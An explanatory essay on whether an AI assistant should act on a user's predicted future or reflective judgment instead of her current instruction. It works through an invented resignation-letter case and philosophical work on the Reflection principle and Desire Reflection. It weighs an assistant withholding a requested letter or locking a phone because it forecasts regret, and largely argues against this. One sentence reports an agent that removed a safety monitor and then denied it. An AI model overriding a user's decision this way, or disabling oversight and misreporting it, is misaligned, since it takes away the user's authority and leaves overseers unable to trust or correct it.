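# When an AI Assistant Should Defer to the Future Judgments of the Person It Serves

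## The question and the terms it needs

Deferring to a person's future judgment means deciding what to do now according to what that person will think later, or would think after more thought. People do this for themselves when they sleep on a decision. An AI assistant, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, faces a similar choice when it has reason to expect that the person instructing it will later see the matter differently. Philosophical work on the question is mostly about belief. Much of it goes back to 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person's current opinions should match the opinions she expects to hold later.

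Developers of AI assistants have had to take a position on this issue because their products now act as well as answer questions. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models that take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their literal instructions, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a new passage about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

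### An illustration

In this invented example, Maya has a bad day at work and at 11:30 that night tells her assistant to send her manager a resignation letter. The assistant has worked with her for two years and can read her email, calendar and employment contract. It predicts that by morning she will probably regret sending the letter.

Maya is the assistant's only principal, meaning the person on whose behalf it acts. Developers already use the term. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, applies it to anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, including businesses and individual users.

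Her current judgment is what she wants or believes when the assistant must act. In this case, she wants to send her resignation letter tonight. Her later judgment is what she will actually want or believe at some later time. Suppose that at eight the next morning, rested and thinking about the rent, she will want to keep the job and will be relieved if the letter is still in her drafts. Her reflective judgment is what she would conclude after getting more information and thinking carefully, whether or not she ever does so. Suppose that after a weekend spent reading her contract and talking to two friends who had left the same firm, she would decide to resign in six weeks, once she had collected her annual bonus.

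Maya's later judgment may differ from her reflective judgment, because a night's sleep may change only her mood. At eight in the morning she could be hurrying for a train and no more thoughtful than she was at midnight. She will also have many later judgments. A year on, settled in other work, she might be glad that the letter went out, so an assistant that follows her later judgment has to choose a date, and it isn't obvious which one. The difficulty with her reflective judgment is that usually nobody observes it. The assistant can check a prediction about Maya's morning by waiting until morning, but if she never spends the weekend thinking, it can't check what she would have concluded.

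A person's deeper aims are also distinct from their future judgments. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to attend to a principal's "immediate desires", meaning the specific outcome requested, and to the "final goals" behind the request. Their example is a programmer who asks for one bug to be fixed and presumably wants the whole program to work. Maya has final goals tonight, such as no longer dreading Mondays. These belong to her current judgment even though she hasn't mentioned them, so an assistant can serve them without guessing what she will think later.

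### Disagreements about facts and about values

Maya at midnight and Maya in the morning could disagree for two quite different reasons.

In one version of the case, she misremembers her contract. She believes the bonus is already hers, but she forfeits it if she gives notice before the end of next month. In the morning she will look it up and wish she had waited. Her aims will not have changed, since both tonight and in the morning she wants to leave and would rather have the money. In the other version, she knows what the contract says. Tonight she cares most about getting away from her manager, but by morning she will care more about security, and no document can show that either attitude is mistaken.

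A rough test is to imagine telling her the missing information. If that would end the disagreement, it was about facts. If she would believe the information and still want the letter sent, the disagreement is at least partly about values. Many real cases are mixed, since someone who learns how little she has saved may also start to care more about savings.

In *Desire Reflection* (2008), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz draws a related distinction between changes of desire. He argues that if you know you will learn something tomorrow that will make you desperate to travel to Hamilton next weekend, you should already want to go, because you know there is a reason even though you don't yet know what it is. A knock on the head that produced the same craving would give you no reason to go. A forecast that "she will want something else tomorrow" leaves out how the change comes about, which is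 what matters. Schwarz's distinction does not settle Maya's second version, in which she wakes up with different priorities without having learned a new fact or suffered an injury.

An assistant can also go wrong when its principal has accurate beliefs and sound values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Claude, describes someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it holds endangered species, which corrupts a belief. It might press the person, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs override environmental ones, which corrupts a value judgment. Or the person might understand the forest accurately and care about it, but run short of time and ask the assistant to draft a public comment, which then fails to express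 their position. Maya's letter could fail in this last way too. She might be right to resign but regret, the next morning, a paragraph the assistant wrote about her manager's character.

### Credence, conditionalization and expected value

The arguments about future selves use a little probability. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, connects credences to action through betting, so a person with a credence of 0.7 in a claim can reasonably pay up to $70 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true. When exactly one of a set of possibilities has to be true, a person's credences in them must add up to 1.

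Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences on new evidence. One sets the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. Suppose the assistant starts with a credence of 0.7 that Maya will regret the letter, then finds a signed job offer from another firm in her inbox.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after finding the offer |
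|---|---|---|
| She regrets it and has no offer | 0.6 | 0 |
| She regrets it and has an offer | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| She does not regret it and has no offer | 0.1 | 0 |
| She does not regret it and has an offer | 0.2 | 0.67 |

The two surviving possibilities had a combined credence of 0.3, so the assistant divides its credence in each by 0.3. Its credence in regret drops from 0.7 to about 0.33. The "no regret" possibility remains twice as likely as its rival, because the offer is equally consistent with both. The new credence in a claim A after learning E is the old credence in A given E, Cr(A & E) / Cr(E), which here is 0.1 / 0.3.

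The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by the credence that it will come about. Schwarz gives an example that illustrates this calculation and also complicates any simple appeal to regret. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1 that gives her a 0.5 chance of winning $1,000. If she does not buy it, an administrative error still gives her a 0.0001 chance of the prize. Buying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and not buying has an expected value of ten cents, so she buys the ticket.

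Some time later, Mary learns whether she won, but she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Either way, she hopes she didn't buy one. If she won, $1,000 is better than $999, and if she lost, losing nothing is better than losing a dollar. She could have been certain from the start that she would hope this, and buying the ticket was still the right choice. In hoping she didn't buy it, she takes the result of the draw as given and ignores how the ticket affected her chances. The example depends on her forgetting, and Maya will remember the letter well enough. Even so, a prediction of regret does not show that an action is a mistake unless we also know what the regret will be based on.

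### Reflection

Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, one's present credence in a claim, given that one's future credence in it will be r, should be r. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes this as Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r, where Cr₀ is credence now and Cr₁ is credence later, and explains it as treating one's future self as an expert. Someone who does not know what she will think later has to average over the possibilities. By the arithmetic in Zollman and Dorst's *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (2024), equal chances of a future credence of 0.6 or 0.2 require a credence of 0.4 now, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

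Suppose a recruiter will tell Maya tomorrow whether there are openings, and she thinks either answer equally likely. Her credence that she would find another job within three months will be 0.6 if there are openings and 0.2 if there are none. Reflection then requires her credence tonight to be 0.4, the average of the two. If it is 0.8 as she writes her letter, she is more confident than she will be whatever the recruiter says. Van Fraassen argued for the principle on the grounds that a bookmaker could offer anyone who violates it a series of bets, each acceptable to them when offered, that together guarantee a loss.

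The averaging gives good advice only if the future self will handle evidence properly. Zollman and Dorst describe an agent who will learn the result of a fair coin toss if it lands heads, but will fail to update and stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected future credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but her credence tonight should be 0.5 because the coin is fair. An assistant would face the same skew if it expected that in the morning Maya would notice every risk of leaving and none of the reasons for it. Briggs's remedy is Qualified Reflection, a version that applies only to someone who is certain they will conditionalize on true evidence.

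A reader of Schwarz's post pointed out another limit. A runner who faces high hurdles today and low ones tomorrow will believe tomorrow that the hurdles on the track are easy to clear, but that is no reason to believe it today. Schwarz agreed that the principle is nonsense for claims that might change from true to false between the two times. "I want to leave" is such a claim, since it may well be true at midnight and false at eight in the morning, whereas "Resigning tonight will cost me the bonus" is equally true at both times. Reflection therefore bears directly on the case if Maya misremembers her contract, but it takes a good deal of extra argument to apply it if her priorities shift.

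### How the assistant's position differs from Maya's

Reflection relates a person's credences to her own future credences. An assistant that defers to a future Maya is deferring to someone other than itself, even when the arithmetic looks the same.

The assistant and Maya both have to predict what she will think tomorrow, but she can use her own memory and her sense of how angry she really is, while the assistant has only messages and calendar entries. It may still predict at least as well as she does, because it may have a record of two earlier resignation letters that she wrote at midnight, deleted at breakfast and may since have forgotten. But suppose its credence of 0.7 that she won't want to send the letter in the morning is exactly right for nights like this one. If it holds back the letter on ten such nights, on about three of them it will block a letter that Maya still wants to send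 in the morning.

The assistant can also change the judgment it is trying to predict. If it tells Maya that she is exhausted and will be sorry, she may wake up sorry partly because it told her so. If it sends the letter, she may spend the morning finding reasons why she was right. Sharma and colleagues give some evidence that assistants affect what people do and regret. Among 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, they found users who had sent messages the AI drafted and then disowned them, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. The true rate is probably higher, since a person who regrets a message has little reason to come back and tell the chatbot.

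The job is also Maya's. She may shut her phone in a drawer at ten o'clock to stop herself from writing to her manager. If the assistant locks the phone, the letter still goes unsent, but the assistant has made the decision instead of Maya. Askell and colleagues include both a user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview and the user's long-term wellbeing among the things Claude must respect. These two considerations may conflict on the night of the letter.

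The question has three competing answers. In the first, the assistant follows Maya's current judgment. It may mention the bonus, but if she still tells it to send the letter, it does. In the second, it acts on her reflective judgment, so it holds the letter tonight and helps her prepare to leave in six weeks. Her opinion at breakfast then matters only as evidence of what she would conclude after careful thought. In the third, the assistant asks and waits. It tells Maya what it expects and why, offers to send the letter at nine, and leaves it in her drafts until she replies.

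The developers' documents draw on all three. Askell and colleagues want Claude to carry out a user's wishes after voicing any disagreement, to accept only the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Maya's request is not ambiguous, so the last rule may not apply to it. Under the revised Model Spec, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, the model should check with the user whenever it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection, even if the request is clear.

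## The case for treating a future self as an expert

People already adopt other people's credences as their own. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) gives the standard example of a weather forecaster. If you regard her as a complete expert on tomorrow's rain and learn that her credence in rain is 0.7, you adopt 0.7 yourself. Before you hear the forecast, you can still trust her conditionally. Your credence in rain is 0.7 on the supposition that hers is 0.7, and the same holds for every other value.

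Under the Reflection principle, Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r, you treat your later self as an expert forecaster. Conditional on your later credence in A being r, your credence in A now should also be r, with no adjustment up or down. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument and the idea that stating a credence is a kind of commitment.

### A sure loss in three bets

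Philosophers call a series of bets a Dutch book if each bet is acceptable when offered but the series is certain to lose overall, as in van Fraassen's example. Briggs gives a general method for constructing one against anyone who violates Reflection, and Maya's dealings with the recruiter provide a numerical example. She thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow her credence in finding another job within three months will be 0.6. Tonight she is so set on leaving that, even supposing her credence will be 0.6 tomorrow, her credence in finding one is 0.8.

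A bookmaker who knows this makes her two offers tonight. He sells her an $80 ticket that pays $100 if she finds a job in time, and he promises to refund the $80 if her credence tomorrow is not 0.6. He also bets her $10 at even odds that her credence tomorrow will not be 0.6. In the morning, if her credence is 0.6, he buys a ticket from her for $60 that pays him $100 if she finds a job in time. Each bet is fair given her credences when she makes it.

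| What happens | Ticket she buys tonight | Bet on tomorrow's credence | Ticket she sells in the morning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence is 0.6 and she finds a job | +$20 | +$10 | −$40 | −$10 |
| Her credence is 0.6 and she finds no job | −$80 | +$10 | +$60 | −$10 |
| Her credence is not 0.6 | $0 | −$10 | no bet | −$10 |

In general, Maya's loss per dollar of stakes is d × (n − r), where d is her credence that she will come to have credence r, and n is her present credence on the supposition that she does. Here that is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.10. If n were lower than r, the bookmaker would take the other side of every bet and still win. He profits unless n equals r, as Reflection requires. To set up the bets, he needs to know Maya's credences but nothing about the job market.

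Philosophers disagree about how much an argument like this proves. David Lewis had earlier used bets spread over time to show that anyone who updates by a rule other than conditionalization can also face a sure loss. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), these arguments are especially controversial partly because they seem to prove too much, and Reflection is the leading example. If Reflection is false, something is wrong with the betting argument for it, and the argument for conditionalization may have the same fault. A few critics, including Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher, hold that a sensible person would foresee the whole series of bets and decline the first ones.

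### Opinion as a commitment

Van Fraassen later stopped using bets to defend Reflection. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he says that betting arguments rest on a model of decision-making that may well be too simple, and he uses a story about a weather forecaster named Piero instead.

Piero prepares a weather forecast for the 6 p.m. news, then updates it overnight for the 8 a.m. news by following a manual he wrote. One evening he announces a 50% chance of rain. A listener studies the manual and finds that the morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. The evening forecast is flawed even if nobody bets with Piero, because someone deciding tonight whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow wants it to be the best available estimate of the morning forecast, and his manual guarantees that it is too high.

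Van Fraassen generalizes from this case to the principle that a person's current opinion must fall within the range of opinions she thinks she may have later. This principle looks weaker than the 1984 formula, and it also covers people whose opinions are too vague to express as a single number. But for someone who has precise credences and knows what they are, it implies the 1984 formula. The proof uses a quantity that is zero unless her credence in A tomorrow is x, in which case it equals 1 − x if A is true and −x if A is false. If her credence tomorrow is x, she will expect the quantity to be x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x = 0. If her credence is anything else, she will know the quantity is zero. All her possible later estimates are therefore zero, so her estimate tonight must be zero too. That is possible only if her credence in A tonight, on the supposition that it will be x tomorrow, is x.

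Piero has a professional reason to fix his manual. To explain why anyone else should care, van Fraassen distinguishes between reporting an opinion and expressing it. He imagines proposing to a woman who replies that she fully intends to marry him and that, statistically, 78% of such intentions lead to a wedding. She may be sincere and her figure may be right, but she is forecasting her own behavior rather than speaking as someone who has made up her mind. On his view, a person who says "I'm 80% sure, and tomorrow, for no good reason, I'll be 60% sure" is treating her beliefs in the same way. He compares this with G. E. Moore's paradoxical sentence "It will rain tomorrow, and I do not believe that it will rain tomorrow", which could be true of someone although nobody could coherently think it about herself.

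The hard cases are people who foresee that their judgment will fail. Ulysses, for example, expects that when he hears the sirens he will believe that steering toward the rocks leads to happiness. Van Fraassen answers with a dilemma. He imagines a scientist who discovers that belief in materialism is caused by a dietary deficiency, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. He thinks she should say that, forewarned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons, rather than predict her conversion as she might predict gray hair. If no amount of care can overcome the deficiency, then in his view what she has in five years will no more be an opinion than words spoken under hypnosis are, and Reflection will not apply to it, just as it does not apply after her death. He concedes that there is a continuum between these extremes, and he places on it a diner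 who has drunk heavily and speaks confidently of driving home.

The defense has a drawback, because it protects the principle by not counting the opinions that would refute it as the person's own. It also doesn't help an assistant. Maya can commit tonight to treating tomorrow's evidence properly, and her confidence in her later opinion may rest partly on that commitment. Her assistant can't make the commitment for her and can only estimate whether she will keep it. Van Fraassen stresses that the principle takes a first-person form. He suggests that its apparent arrogance, trusting one's own opinion in a way one would never trust another person's, may be a logical illusion.

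### A drug, and a man called Rational Joe

David Christensen published the best-known counterexample to Reflection in 1991, and Briggs retells it. A drug called LSQ makes people believe, with credence 0.99, that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it before tomorrow, you can be certain that your credence that you can fly will be 0.99 tomorrow, so by Reflection it should be 0.99 today. That is plainly bad advice, since taking a drug is no evidence that you can fly.

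Christensen concluded that a betting loss spread over time does not expose any irrationality. Believing a claim and its negation at once is a conflict that matters, but believing one on Monday and the other on Tuesday is like a disagreement between two people. Suppose Maya's credence that she will find a job is 0.8 and her sister's is 0.6. A bookmaker can sell Maya a ticket that pays $100 if she finds one for $80, buy the same ticket from her sister for $60, and keep $20 whatever happens, although neither has made a mistake. In *Epistemic Self-Respect*, Christensen adds that there is nothing odd about believing that you can't fly but that tomorrow you will think you can, though it sounds wrong to believe that you can't fly but that you currently believe you can.

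Briggs thinks this goes too far. Planning and drawing inferences require some fit between a person's earlier and later opinions, and the past and future selves of someone who manages her beliefs properly will agree more than two strangers would. For example, if Maya decides tonight to check her contract in the morning before doing anything, her plan makes sense only if she expects to respond to what she reads in a way she would accept now.

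Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 1994 that Reflection describes a mildly idealized person, whom they called Rational Joe. Joe avoids obvious blunders, corrects his mistakes when he notices them and expects to stay rational. He thinks he may misjudge tomorrow how strongly his evidence supports a claim, but he expects his overestimates and underestimates to balance out on average. So although any particular later credence may be wrong, the average of the credences he might have is right, and he obeys Reflection.

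Most people have faults that they know about and can't correct. Briggs compares copying Joe to copying angels by never apologizing for past mistakes, which is a good policy only for angels. The useful part of the proposal for an assistant is its attention to whether errors lean in one direction. Maya's morning judgment would still be a fair guide on average if its mistakes were random, but not if she is reliably gloomy after a bad night.

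### Qualified Reflection

Several philosophers had already suggested informally that people should defer to their later selves only when they trust those selves' memory and judgment. Briggs turned this into two exact conditions. Let B stand for any of the things that a person might learn between now and later. She satisfies the conditions if she is certain that:

- for every B, her later credence in A given B will equal her present credence in A given B
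- whatever she comes to be certain of as evidence will be true.

Briggs also makes the idealizing assumptions that the person knows her own credences perfectly and can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update. The possible bodies of evidence must also be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so that she will learn exactly one of them.

Given these assumptions, Reflection can be proved without appealing to bets. Suppose Maya could learn one of three things tomorrow. There is a 0.3 chance that the recruiter has openings, a 0.2 chance that he has none but a former colleague offers to recommend her, and a 0.5 chance that she hears nothing useful. Either piece of good news would raise her credence that she will find a job to 0.6, and hearing nothing useful would lower it to 0.2. Now suppose that tomorrow her credence will be 0.6. Since her evidence will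 be true, either there are openings or the colleague has offered to recommend her. Since she will update as she now thinks she should, her present credence given either of these is already 0.6. Her present credence given that tomorrow's will be 0.6 is therefore (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The same reasoning works for any number of kinds of evidence that lead to the same later credence r, because the average of numbers that all equal r is r.

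The proof assumes that Maya has already worked out tonight, at least implicitly, what she ought to think if there are openings and if there aren't. In deferring to her future self, she treats that self as an expert only in the sense that tomorrow she will know which of these verdicts to use.

The conditions concern what she is certain of, and this matters because someone who will in fact update perfectly, but suspects that she won't, has no obligation to obey Reflection. Van Fraassen claimed that anyone who always conditionalizes satisfies his general principle, because her present credence is an average of the credences she would adopt after each possible discovery. Briggs credits Jonathan Weisberg with finding the gap in this argument, which is that the opinions a person might actually reach are not always the ones she thinks she might reach.

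Even the assumption of perfect self-knowledge can be disputed. Christensen thinks it could be rational to take psychologists seriously if they told him that, like most people in his culture, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. But the probability that he is the Messiah, given that he has that credence, is still below one in a million, because far more people suspect it of themselves than could be right. If he is right, Reflection can fail even for a person's present opinions. Briggs's assumption excludes this case by stipulation.

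The algebra doesn't require the two sets of credences to belong to the same person, so an assistant can ask whether it meets the conditions for deferring to Maya. It must be certain that she will end up with the credence it would assign if it learned what she learns. This condition fails whenever the assistant knows something relevant that she won't find out by morning. If it has read the clause about the bonus and she won't have read it by breakfast, it shouldn't defer to her credence then that resigning would cost her nothing.

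### Correcting for expected error

Hardly anyone satisfies the two conditions exactly, and Qualified Reflection gives no advice to someone with even a slight suspicion that she will update badly. For everyone else there is Distorted Reflection:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the person's expected departure from conditionalizing on true evidence when she arrives at credence r. For each body of evidence she might have when she arrives at r, the gap is r minus the credence she now thinks would be right in that case. D is the average of these gaps, each weighted by the probability that she has that evidence given that she arrives at r. If she expects to be overconfident, D is positive. If an assistant expects Maya's estimate of her job prospects after a bad night to be 0.1 lower than her evidence supports, D is −0.1, and predicting that she will say 0.3 gives the assistant reason to have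 a credence of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

In the LSQ case, suppose that your credence today that you can fly is 0.001, and that no evidence you could get by tomorrow would justify a credence of 0.99. Having that credence tomorrow would then have no bearing on whether you can fly. D is 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989, and your credence today that you can fly, supposing that you will be almost sure of it tomorrow, remains 0.99 − 0.989 = 0.001.

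Briggs also considers a version in which you could have good evidence that you can fly, because God might descend from the clouds and announce it in a booming voice. If you take the drug, LSQ, you will believe that this has happened whether it has or not. Suppose the announcement has a probability of 0.001 and, independently, there is an even chance you will take LSQ. If you later become nearly sure that you can fly, the drug is almost certainly responsible. D is about 0.987, so your credence today that you can fly, supposing you will later be nearly sure of it, should be about 0.003. If taking the drug is as improbable as the announcement, D falls to about 0.494 and that credence rises to roughly 0.5. A strange later belief deserves more weight as it becomes more likely to have come from good evidence than from a distorting influence such as the drug.

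The formula also explains Joe's case. D can be near zero either because a person expects to update almost perfectly or because she expects large errors that cancel out. Briggs calls the second situation a lucky coincidence, since she obeys Reflection only because she doesn't know which way she will go wrong.

Distorted Reflection is true of everyone because it is little more than a rearrangement of definitions. D equals r minus the credence that the formula is supposed to deliver. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also follows from the probability calculus and is useful because it breaks a hard quantity into easier ones. But someone has to supply the easier quantities, so an assistant that has no idea whether Maya's mornings make her too gloomy or just realistic can't get the answer from the formula.

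Briggs applies the same tools to cases involving forgotten dinners, doctored memories, a persuasive magician who may only be guessing, and a university that might change its students' standards of belief. In most versions of these cases, as with LSQ, the person suspects that she will not conditionalize on true evidence, so she isn't required to follow Reflection.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

This still leaves the bookmaker. If someone who violates Reflection can be perfectly reasonable, it needs explaining why she is certain to lose money.

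According to Briggs, a Dutch book can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because her beliefs cannot all be true. Someone who believes that she believes both is only doubting herself. Her belief about herself could be true, and she may have good evidence for it.

We can use bets to distinguish the two. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that he will find a job and also 0.6 that he won't. He will pay $60 for a $100 ticket on each outcome, so he will spend $120 and collect $100. He is incoherent, since those tickets lose him $20 in every possible world, including worlds in which he has quite different credences.

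Maya's bets, by contrast, could have made money. If her credence tomorrow is 0.3, the bookmaker never offers her the morning ticket, and she loses $10 on the bets she made tonight. But if her credence had risen to 0.6 and she had found a job, the same two bets would have won her $30. The bookmaker can't lose, but only because her credence tomorrow determines both who wins the bet about it and whether she accepts the morning ticket that takes her winnings away. If we hold her bets fixed and vary her credence, her loss is no longer guaranteed.

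The Dutch book against people who refuse to conditionalize passes this test, so it reveals real incoherence. None of its bets are about the person's own opinions, and Lewis assumed that she can't be mistaken about her evidence, so the combined bets lose in every world compatible with what she has learned. Briggs can therefore keep the argument for conditionalization and reject the one for unrestricted Reflection. Someone who violates Reflection suspects that she will fail to conditionalize. Sometimes that suspicion is correct, and a person who may be force-fed LSQ should have it. Maya makes no logical error if she thinks that she will wake up too pessimistic to judge her prospects fairly.

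### When the later self deserves deference

In 1995, Luc Bovens offered a counterexample to Reflection that involves no drugs or lapse of reason. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most small-town scientists who think they have made such a discovery come to doubt it, justifiably, within three months. Reflection implies that she should lower her confidence now. The objection is that she should stand by her work until the contrary evidence arrives, because expecting evidence is not the same as having it.

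Briggs sides with Reflection here. The scientist expects to learn true things and to respond to them properly, so she satisfies both conditions and should defer. If she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that in three months her credence will be 0.01 and a 0.1 chance that it will be 0.95, her credence today should be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.104, however convincing her current data look. This seems right, because she already has evidence from what happened to other people in her position. Briggs allows that she may have practical reasons to believe more strongly than this, since confidence may help a scientific career, but those are not reasons to think the hypothesis is true. The verdict would change if she expected misleading results to make her give up a good idea.

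The scientist's case is the closest in this literature to the version of Maya's case that most favors deference. Suppose that on several earlier nights Maya was certain that her employer owed her money, and each time she checked the paperwork the next morning and found that she was wrong. Then both she and her assistant should doubt tonight's certainty that the bonus is hers, even before she opens the contract. However, this kind of calculation settles only how confident she should be that the bonus is safe, not whether to send the letter.

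### From beliefs to desires

People who foresee regret usually have more than a factual correction in mind. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposed a counterpart of Reflection for desire. Under Desire Reflection, how desirable you now find something should equal your present expectation of how desirable you will find it later:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Arntzenius presents this as a version of what he calls Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf's song about regretting nothing. According to the maxim, a rational person can never predict that they will regret a choice they are making.

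Arntzenius doesn't object to changing tastes, such as liking bananas better than oranges today and knowing that tomorrow you will like oranges better. But he rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that same lunch. His argument begins with another way to lose money. Suppose your default order at a breakfast stand is orange juice. Today you would pay 10 cents to have coffee the day after tomorrow instead, but you know that tomorrow you would pay 10 cents to change it back. You would then have paid 20 cents for the orange juice you were going to get anyway. Arntzenius concedes that you could foresee this and refuse to pay the first time, but he still finds such predictable reversals worrying.

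Van Fraassen tells a similar story about a boy called Pierino, who now values one block as much as three marbles but in a year will value one marble as much as three blocks. He sells three marbles today for one block and buys them back next year for nine blocks, which leaves him eight blocks poorer. He learns nothing about blocks or marbles in the meantime. If a sure loss were enough to show that he should agree with his later self, he would have to agree no matter why his preferences changed. He could also avoid the loss by keeping his present preferences, so the loss is no reason to think the later ones are better.

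Arntzenius's own argument requires only a narrower principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which prohibits foreseeable reversals of desire that come about merely through conditionalizing on evidence. To support it, he imagines a friend who starts out with the same beliefs and basic preferences as you, then learns something more, and may advise you but may not tell you what he has learned. You should surely take his advice. A future self who differs from you only in being better informed is in the same position as the friend. The example depends on the friend being forbidden to share what he has learned, but an assistant that has read Maya's contract is normally free to tell her what it says.

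Even the narrow principle must be stated carefully. In reply to Arntzenius, Schwarz gives a lottery example in which Mary is right to buy a ticket that she is certain to wish she hadn't bought. If she expects to buy the ticket, she expects that not having bought it will later seem worth about $500 to her, although not buying is worth close to nothing to her before the draw. Schwarz accepts a conditional version of the principle, D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x, and shows that it follows from Reflection about beliefs as long as desires change only in response to evidence. Mary satisfies this version because, supposing that not buying will later seem worth $1,000 to her, she must be about to win, and winning without having paid for a ticket is worth $1,000 to her now.

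Under causal decision theory, people choose acts for what they are likely to cause. Arntzenius's proof that this theory satisfies his principle in an indeterministic world covers information about how things stood before the act. Mary's later information is about the draw, and her chance of winning it depended on whether she bought a ticket. This difference matters for predictions of regret. The bonus terms in Maya's contract were fixed before midnight, so if reading them would make her wish she had waited, that is a reason to wait. But whether her manager begs her to stay or walks her out of the building depends partly on whether she sends the letter, so a wish she forms after seeing the result may be no better a guide than Mary's.

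In all of these results, basic preferences stay fixed and only information changes, so learning supports deference about facts more directly than deference about values. When Maya's later self corrects her about the bonus, both selves are trying to get the same thing right, and Maya already accepts tonight that she should wait if the contract says she forfeits the money. If she instead wakes up caring more about security and less about escaping her manager, there may be no discovery that would have led her to approve of that change in advance. D has no obvious meaning in that case either, since it measures the distance between an opinion and what the evidence supports. Anyone who thinks the morning's priorities are wiser than the midnight ones has to argue for that on other grounds.

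## The case for following the principal's current judgment

The argument for sending Maya's letter tonight is that the decision belongs to her and she made it at 11:30, whether or not her priorities then are wiser than the ones she will have in the morning. On this view, the assistant first tells her anything she would want to know, such as the term about the bonus, and then does what she asks. If she gives a different instruction tomorrow, the assistant follows that one, so the view doesn't lock in the preferences she had when she first set the assistant up.

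### Authority and records

Authority over a decision doesn't usually go to whoever would make it best. A competent patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon rightly thinks she needs. The surgeon's knowledge gives him a reason to explain the risks again, but no right to operate. Similarly, an assistant that got better at forecasting Maya's regrets would become a better adviser without gaining any right to decide where she works.

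A company that trains its assistant to overrule people does so for all of its users at once. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a similar reason for having models follow instructions within fixed limits. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For example, OpenAI wants the model to write a business plan for a tobacco company without demanding an ethical justification from the user. The argument concerns the good of society, but it seems to apply to a user's own good too. An assistant that held back resignation letters written after a bad day at work would be applying one company's idea of prudence to all of its users.

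Instructions also leave a record. Maya, the developer or a court can compare her message with what the assistant did, but a forecast of her feelings is much harder to audit. If the assistant holds the letter because it expects her to regret sending it, and she wakes up furious that it never went out, the assistant can always answer that she is still upset and will agree next week. OpenAI makes a related point about defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, which users can change only by asking explicitly. Those defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and an explicit request keeps the change visible. Records matter more if assistants sometimes misreport what they have done. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

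Maya will also have many later judgments, and an assistant that may choose among them can nearly always find one to justify interfering. It could cite her relief at eight tomorrow to justify holding the letter, or her contentment next year to justify sending a letter she had decided to delete. People tend to accept how things turned out, so "she'll thank me later" may well be true whichever way the assistant interferes.

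A developer could tighten this by fixing the date and the threshold in advance, so that the assistant blocks a letter only when it forecasts at least a 90% chance that Maya will regret it the next morning. The assistant then couldn't pick whichever future date justified blocking the letter. But even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, Maya wouldn't have regretted up to one in ten of the blocked letters, and someone else would have chosen the threshold for her.

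### Reasons that come from present aims

Philosophers disagree about what gives a person reasons to act. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, contrasts the desire-based view, that only a person's desires give her reasons, with the value-based view, that only objective facts about value do. Hybrid views accept both sources. Anyone who holds a desire-based or hybrid view must then decide whether a person's future desires give her reasons to act now.

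Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sets out one answer, the present-aim theory. In its simplest form, it holds that a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfill her current aims. Parfit used it against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of her own life. Under that theory, Maya may disregard her sister's aims because they aren't hers, but she may not disregard the aims she will have at sixty, even though she doesn't have them yet. Parfit argued that if it matters whose aim it is, it may also matter when she has it. He also pointed to past desires. A man who wanted to be a poet in his youth, but has since lost interest, seems to have no reason to write poems now. Someone who thinks that desires Maya hasn't formed yet give her reasons tonight has to explain why desires she no longer has don't.

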